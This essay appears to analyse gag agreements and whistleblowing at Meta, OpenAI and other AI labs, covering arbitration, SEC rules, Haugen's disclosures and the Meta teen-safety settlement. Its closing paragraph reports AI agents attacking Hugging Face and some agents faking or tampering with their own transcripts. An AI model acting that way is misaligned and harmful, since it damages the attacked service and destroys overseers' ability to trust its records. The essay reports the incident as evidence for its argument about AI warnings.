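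Wynn-Williams sat silently through a panel at Hay on 31 May with the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the academic Tim Wu. The organisers had agreed not to sell her book. Meta still asked for further sanctions, arguing that her fellow panellists were critics of the company and that the controversy had sold copies. It also wanted an advance list of her appearances. Meta has a point about the silence, because she admits it was partly a protest, and a protest against a gag is good publicity for the book. But cancelling would have made news too, which by Meta's reasoning might also have been promotion.

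Wynn-Williams says she has turned down hundreds of invitations to discuss the book, including interviews with CNN and the *New York Times*, and has lost paid work unrelated to Meta. She gives no total for these losses. In a *Guardian* essay that Wilkins quotes, she describes the effect on ordinary conversation: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them." Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* says she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026. In the lecture, she had to avoid speaking directly about her experience at Facebook. She told the audience that she was scared, and spoke of being "crushed and bankrupted".

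### The federal lawsuit

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in California on 25 June 2026, asking a federal court to cancel the interim award and halt the arbitration. At a hearing on 20 August, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the $780,000. That argument is strong in an American court because judges readily enforce arbitration agreements and seldom second-guess arbitrators. Her lawyers offer several counterarguments.

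A **prior restraint** is an order that forbids speech before anyone has ruled the speech unlawful, and American courts almost never allow one. But the First Amendment restrains the government, and Meta is a private company enforcing a promise. Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, argues that an arbitrator may not grant what the Constitution would stop a court from granting. The motion cites *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court barred state courts from enforcing private agreements that kept Black families from buying homes. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) favors Meta. In that case, the Court held that the First Amendment did not shield newspapers from a claim for damages after they broke a promise to keep a source's name secret. Because *Cohen* concerned damages rather than an order to keep quiet, Wynn-Williams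 could win this argument, get the award lifted and still face the claim for $50,000 a breach.

A 2022 federal act on forced arbitration lets a person who alleges sexual harassment refuse arbitration if she agreed to it before the dispute arose. A court, not the arbitrator, decides whether the act applies. If the act applies to Wynn-Williams, Meta would have to bring its whole claim in open court. But she agreed to arbitration after the alleged harassment and after Facebook had investigated her boss, so Meta can argue that the dispute arose before she agreed. She must also show that a dispute over her book, which covers China and Myanmar as well as harassment, "relates to" a harassment dispute.

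**Duress.** Wynn-Williams says she had no real choice about signing. She was still dealing with complications from a birth that had nearly killed her, her family needed the health cover, and Facebook owed her about $329,000 for work expenses, including Zuckerberg's hotel rooms. She says Facebook would not let her claim the expenses unless she signed. This is her best point, because California employers must reimburse necessary work expenses anyway, and a company should not demand silence in exchange for money it already owes. Her delay weakens her case, because California law expects a person who wants to undo a contract for duress to act promptly and offer to return what she received, and she waited more than eight years to sue.

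Wynn-Williams says that Facebook itself broke the agreement, which required it to pay the expenses, by repaying only about $18,000 and refusing the other $311,000. A serious breach by one side can release the other from its promises. This argument depends less on her word than the claim of duress does, because accounting records could largely settle what Facebook paid.

In 2018 Facebook announced that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on both statements when she decided to publish. She overstates the second in her complaint by treating it as a promise not to enforce such clauses. The board was describing employment agreements, and the words she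 quotes do not mention severance agreements that people had already signed.

The board made its 2022 statement in response to a shareholder resolution that Wynn-Williams had helped to organise. The resolution asked Meta to commit to California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in January 2022 and voids any term in a separation agreement that prohibits disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". The act fits her harassment allegations well, but she signed her agreement in 2017, and California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier contracts unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

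**Labour law.** Federal law protects employees who discuss their working conditions with one another and with outsiders. Wynn-Williams cites a 2024 labour-board decision against Meta to argue that section 9 violates this law. The law does not protect supervisors, which may exclude her because she was a director of global public policy. She argues that by 2017 her boss had taken away any independent say she had over hiring and managing staff. Most researchers and engineers at an AI lab would not face this obstacle because they are not supervisors.

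Maitlis on 2 December and Wilkins on 4 December both described the restrictions as still in force. Neither mentions a ruling from the federal judge or a result from the full arbitration hearing, which had been due in October. Wynn-Williams also wants the court to stop Meta enforcing the same wording against any other current or former employee. Such a ruling would help people in Meta's AI teams who have signed similar terms.

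### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that they were not allowed to mention. Facebook had paid Wynn-Williams to sign hers, but OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity its employees had already earned if they refused.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that spring and soon afterwards signed the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign the agreement. According to the *New York Times*, his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he had not signed, he was free to talk about the agreement.

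OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. Piper then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual. A release on those terms would not have freed Wynn-Williams, because Section 9 of her agreement bound Facebook as well as her.

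OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report, under pressure from the press and its own staff, though no court had ruled against it. Meta has continued its case despite far more publicity. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's terms threatened current employees, who would one day leave, and the company needed to keep their trust.

### The SEC's rule against gags

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, barred disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC, and made employees waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms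 from its departure process.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication. The SEC can act on an agreement's wording alone, even if no employee has kept quiet because of it. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the privately held energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 to settle charges that its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

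Wynn-Williams cites the rule to challenge section 4 of her own agreement. She argues that the section unlawfully denies her a reward if the SEC acts on the 78-page report she filed with it in April 2024. Meta could plausibly reply that section 4 covers claims an agency brings "on your behalf", as the federal employment-discrimination agency sometimes does for a worker. The SEC instead sues on its own behalf and pays informants for information.

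The rule would not rescue her book, because it protects communication with the SEC and *Careless People* is addressed to everyone.

### Anthropic and the other labs

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about this, and promised that the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 made a general commitment that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist.

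That policy covers most of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted from their first principle, but the company can rewrite it, and it does not help former employees whose complaints are about something other than safety. Labs do not routinely publish their exit agreements. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's terms because people leaked them and one person refused to sign.

### What a signature can waive

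Suppose the safety tester resigns and the lab offers her six months' pay to sign a clause like section 9. She can validly promise to keep trade secrets, to take most disputes to arbitration, and not to criticise the lab's lawful conduct even when the criticism is true.

An AI lab employee cannot sign away her right to report securities violations to the SEC, and the SEC treats a waiver of its whistleblower rewards as a breach of Rule 21F-17. No private contract excuses her from a subpoena. If she works in California, the Silenced No More Act protects her freedom to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, including publicly, and SB 53 bars the lab from using a contract to block the reports of catastrophic danger that the law protects. A British ban due to start in January 2027 is narrower and, as Maitlis describes it, covers agreements that hide harassment or discrimination.

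If the tester thinks that managers were reckless but broke no law, signing the exit agreement could take away her right to tell the public so. She can keep that right by turning down the six months' pay. Before she decides, she should read both the agreement and the terms of her shares, because part of OpenAI's power to take back vested equity came from the documents of the company that held the equity.

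## What the disclosures changed

Haugen's documents helped start an investigation that ended in August 2026 with Meta agreeing to pay US states up to $17.1 billion, although the states gathered much of the evidence themselves. Wynn-Williams's book became a bestseller and led to a Senate hearing, but no regulator has announced a penalty because of it. The Right to Warn letter helped supply Congress with a witness, but its influence on legislation is harder to trace.

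### The research on teenage girls

The best known of Haugen's documents is a 2019 slide that reads "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". It summarised a survey in which Instagram users in several countries said which of twelve problems, such as loneliness or anxiety, they had recently experienced. Those who had a problem then said whether Instagram made it better, worse or no different. Among teenage girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32 per cent said Instagram made this worse, 22 per cent said Instagram made it better, and the rest saw no effect.

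Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, objected that the *Wall Street Journal* had misread the work. The 32 per cent figure was a share of girls who already had the problem, not of all girls. On the other eleven problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The surveys also recorded only what teenagers believed about Instagram, so they cannot establish what caused the teenagers' distress. Some findings came from just 40 teenagers.

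Raychoudhury was right about whom the percentage described, and the confusion has persisted. The figures of 13.5 per cent for suicidal thoughts and 17 per cent for eating problems appear to have the same limit. Yet Haugen's lawyers gave them to the SEC as shares of teenage girls on Instagram, and Ortutay repeated them in much the same form in 2023. The point about causes is also sound. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, but studies that measure their use and well-being find much weaker links.

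But Facebook's own staff had written the slide's headline. A small percentage can also be a lot of people. Facebook said that around 1 per cent of teenagers in a separate survey of about 2,500 in Britain and the United States reported suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. The *Journal* put the app's daily teenage users in the United States at about 22 million, and 1 per cent of those would be 220,000. The research is weak evidence of what Instagram does to girls but much better evidence of what Facebook knew about their complaints. A lawyer trying to prove that a company deceived the public mainly needs evidence of what it knew.

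### Hearings and new laws

Haugen had testified to Congress twice by February 2022, according to Popovich (2022), in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*. That month her lawyers filed two more complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled investors about its work against misinformation on Covid and the climate. Her lawyers had chosen the SEC partly because it was likely to act, but it has not announced a case against Meta over any of her complaints. The SEC rarely comments on investigations it drops, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected her lawyers' theory or never pursued it.

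In Europe, Haugen joined debates that were already well advanced. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, which would require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. She spoke in favour of it at the European Parliament in November 2021, a visit recalled in *Meta will complain for as long as it can* (Jahn, 2026). In May 2021, the British government had published a draft of what became the Online Safety Act. The parliamentary committee examining the draft heard her that October and drew on her evidence in its report. Both laws would probably have passed without her, but she gave their supporters an insider's account of why platforms needed outside supervision.

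Frances Haugen's influence is easier to see in an American bill that failed, the Kids Online Safety Act. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it four months after leading her hearing. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, and the sponsors had to start again in 2025. When Meta settled with the states the following year, Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* noted that US law still did not require most of what the company agreed to do.

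### The states' case

State attorneys general were worried about Instagram before they saw any of Haugen's documents. In May 2021, 44 of them urged Facebook to abandon its plan for a version of the app for children under 13. Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) traces their later investigation to that plan. Facebook paused the plan in September 2021, two weeks after the *Journal* published the teen research.

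The attorneys general announced the investigation that November. The lead state's press release, the Tennessee Attorney General's *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021), cites Meta's own documents and testimony to Congress, and does not present the children's app as the reason. Next TV's *State AGs Launch Instagram Investigation* says the investigation stemmed "in part" from the research Haugen had given Congress. The planned app had already made the attorneys general wary of Facebook, and the documents gave them reason to suspect that the company was misleading the public about its existing product.

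Thirty-three states sued Meta together in federal court in October 2023. They accused it of designing features that encouraged compulsive use, hiding the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Haugen said in LAist's *California Leads Coalition Suing Meta Over Alleged Harms* that she had not imagined her disclosure leading to a lawsuit on this scale.

By then the states had much more than Haugen's documents. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. Their complaint described charts of Instagram's reach among 11- and 12-year-olds and a report to Zuckerberg on four million users under 13. In June 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the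 deception claims to trial. She also ruled that if the children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met its rules on parental notice and consent, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers, apparently Arturo Béjar and George Volichenko, not Haugen. Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted in public (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). Shortly before the trial, Meta tried to stop a whistleblower from testifying by accusing the states of failing to preserve evidence. The judge called this a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness" (Law360, *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*).

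Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram, testified that only 0.165 per cent of teenagers turned on "Take a Break", a feature that prompted them to stop scrolling for ten minutes. He said that when he raised the low figures, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly "to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Instagram had launched the feature in December 2021, the day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, appeared before the Senate. The launch looked like a response to Haugen, and five years later the feature became evidence against Meta.

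The states also showed jurors a 2023 slide deck on how Meta responds to regulation. One slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The next morning, the two sides brought the judge a settlement. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* gives much of the credit to the states' lawyers, who changed strategy mid-trial.

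Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, 26 August. Press reports give different counts of the states because 29 took the federal case to trial, while 51 attorneys general, including those of Washington, DC, and three territories, joined the settlement. The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* puts the payment at at least $12.1 billion, and Texas gets more than $1 billion on top of that. The rest of the $17.1 billion depends on rival platforms accepting similar terms. Meta denied liability.

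The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, blocks most use between midnight and 6 a.m. and hides the number of likes, unless a parent changes these settings. Messaging and long videos do not count towards the time limit. An independent auditor will report to the attorneys general. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many of the terms overlap with protections Meta already claimed to offer, and that the company may go on using data about teenagers' behaviour to keep them on the app.

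Haugen's disclosures probably led to the case sooner and showed investigators what kind of research to demand. It then took subpoenas, other witnesses and nearly five years of investigation and litigation to get an order that Meta had to obey. Meta might have faced a similar case without her, since states have also sued TikTok, which never suffered a leak on the same scale. But the states' investigation of TikTok came after her disclosures and may owe something to them.

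### Meta's research after the leak

Haugen's disclosure may also have made later disclosures harder. In October 2021 Facebook restricted access to some internal message boards about safety, and Platformer writes that Meta "dramatically curtailed internal research and data sharing" after her revelations.

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who used to research Meta's virtual-reality products, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had suppressed research on harm to children. According to documents that they and other current and former staff gave Congress, Meta introduced new rules for studying sensitive subjects about six weeks after Haugen's leak. Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers, which could keep their communications confidential in court, and avoid words such as "illegal". Sattizahn also described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults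 had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager had the recording deleted.

Meta said that the allegations were a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division. That number shows that research continued, but not whether lawyers had changed the questions or the findings.

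Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, saw some of the advice from Meta's lawyers and found that they had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Communications between lawyer and client normally stay secret, but she applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026), which supports Meta, argues that lawyers routinely give companies such advice.

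Other judges have not settled the matter. In the states' federal case, a magistrate judge refused to apply the same exception, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The District of Columbia's highest court later let the orders to disclose communications stand, but only because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have them lifted, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. At the Oakland trial, the states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before Mosseri saw it. Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports that he said this was "all news to me".

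The evidence that lawyers screened research is strong, but it's less certain that they did so because of Haugen, since the lawsuits gave them the same motive. Meta had also dropped unfavorable research before she left. Court filings describe a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta ended the project and says the study's method was flawed.

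### *Careless People*

Wynn-Williams's book sold 60,000 copies in the United States in its first week and reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list. Many people credited Meta for the sales, because the arbitrator's order drew attention to a powerful company's attempt to stop the book. Meta has since argued in a request for sanctions that controversy increases sales.

The order may not have been the main reason for the book's sales. The book was already in the shops and the news, with damaging stories about famous people, and the order kept the author from giving the interviews that normally sell a memoir. The arbitrator ruled on the second day, so the first week's total reflects both the order and the launch. The order probably increased sales, but nobody has shown by how much.

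The book has led to less official action. Senators held the April 2025 hearing and demanded records about Facebook's plans for China, but neither the SEC nor the Justice Department has announced action on the complaints Wynn-Williams says she filed. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh raised Wynn-Williams's treatment in a Commons debate on employment rights. The government had proposed its restrictions on gag clauses two months earlier, so her case served as an example for that law but did not prompt it.

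### The Right to Warn letter

William Saunders, one of the signatories, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing devoted to AI insiders in September 2024, three months after the letter. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had not signed it, also testified. The letter helped make Saunders known, although the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements had already drawn attention to the company's former staff.

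It is less clear whether the letter influenced legislators. California's senate had passed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill with whistleblower protections, two weeks before the letter appeared. The governor vetoed it, and its sponsor returned with SB 53. The opening findings of SB 53 credit a group of experts convened by the governor, and neither SB 53 nor the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act mentions the letter. Bills seldom name what inspired them, so this doesn't rule out influence. The federal bill does follow the letter's argument that employees need protection even when nobody has broken a law. But Senator Grassley, its lead sponsor, had also questioned OpenAI in August 2024 about its agreements with staff, after whistleblowers complained to the SEC. The letter was one of several pressures on legislators, and the others didn't depend on it.

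### What would persuade outsiders about AI

Facebook had surveyed teenagers who were already using Instagram, but many AI warnings concern harms that have not happened, such as a future model helping someone make a biological weapon. Employees who give these warnings are at a disadvantage because they have no count of victims to disclose. The disadvantage is smaller than it seems, since a disclosure can be damaging without measuring harm. The break-reminder figure was damaging because it showed that almost no teenagers used a safety feature Meta had promoted.

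The safety tester from the earlier sections could have similar evidence. Suppose she has a plan for three weeks of tests, a manager's message cutting them to four days, and the lab's public statement that it tested the model fully. Outsiders could see that the statement was false without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is. If the lab had made no such statement, her documents would show that it rushed the tests, but she would still have to persuade people that this mattered.

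Test results could show the danger itself, but they could be disputed in the same way as the Instagram slide. "The model helped in one attempt out of three" means little until outsiders know what the task was, how much the user already knew, and how well people did with an ordinary search engine. Publishing those details for a biological test might help an attacker. A regulator with its own experts could examine them in private, but a newspaper's readers could not check its conclusion if it withheld them.

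Some AI failures have already happened and can be counted. Platformer reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and found that 700 agents had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Such records are closer to Haugen's documents than any forecast is, though people can still disagree about what they imply for more capable systems. METR also found that some of the agents were finding ways to fake or tamper with their own transcripts, a weakness that a survey of teenagers does not have.
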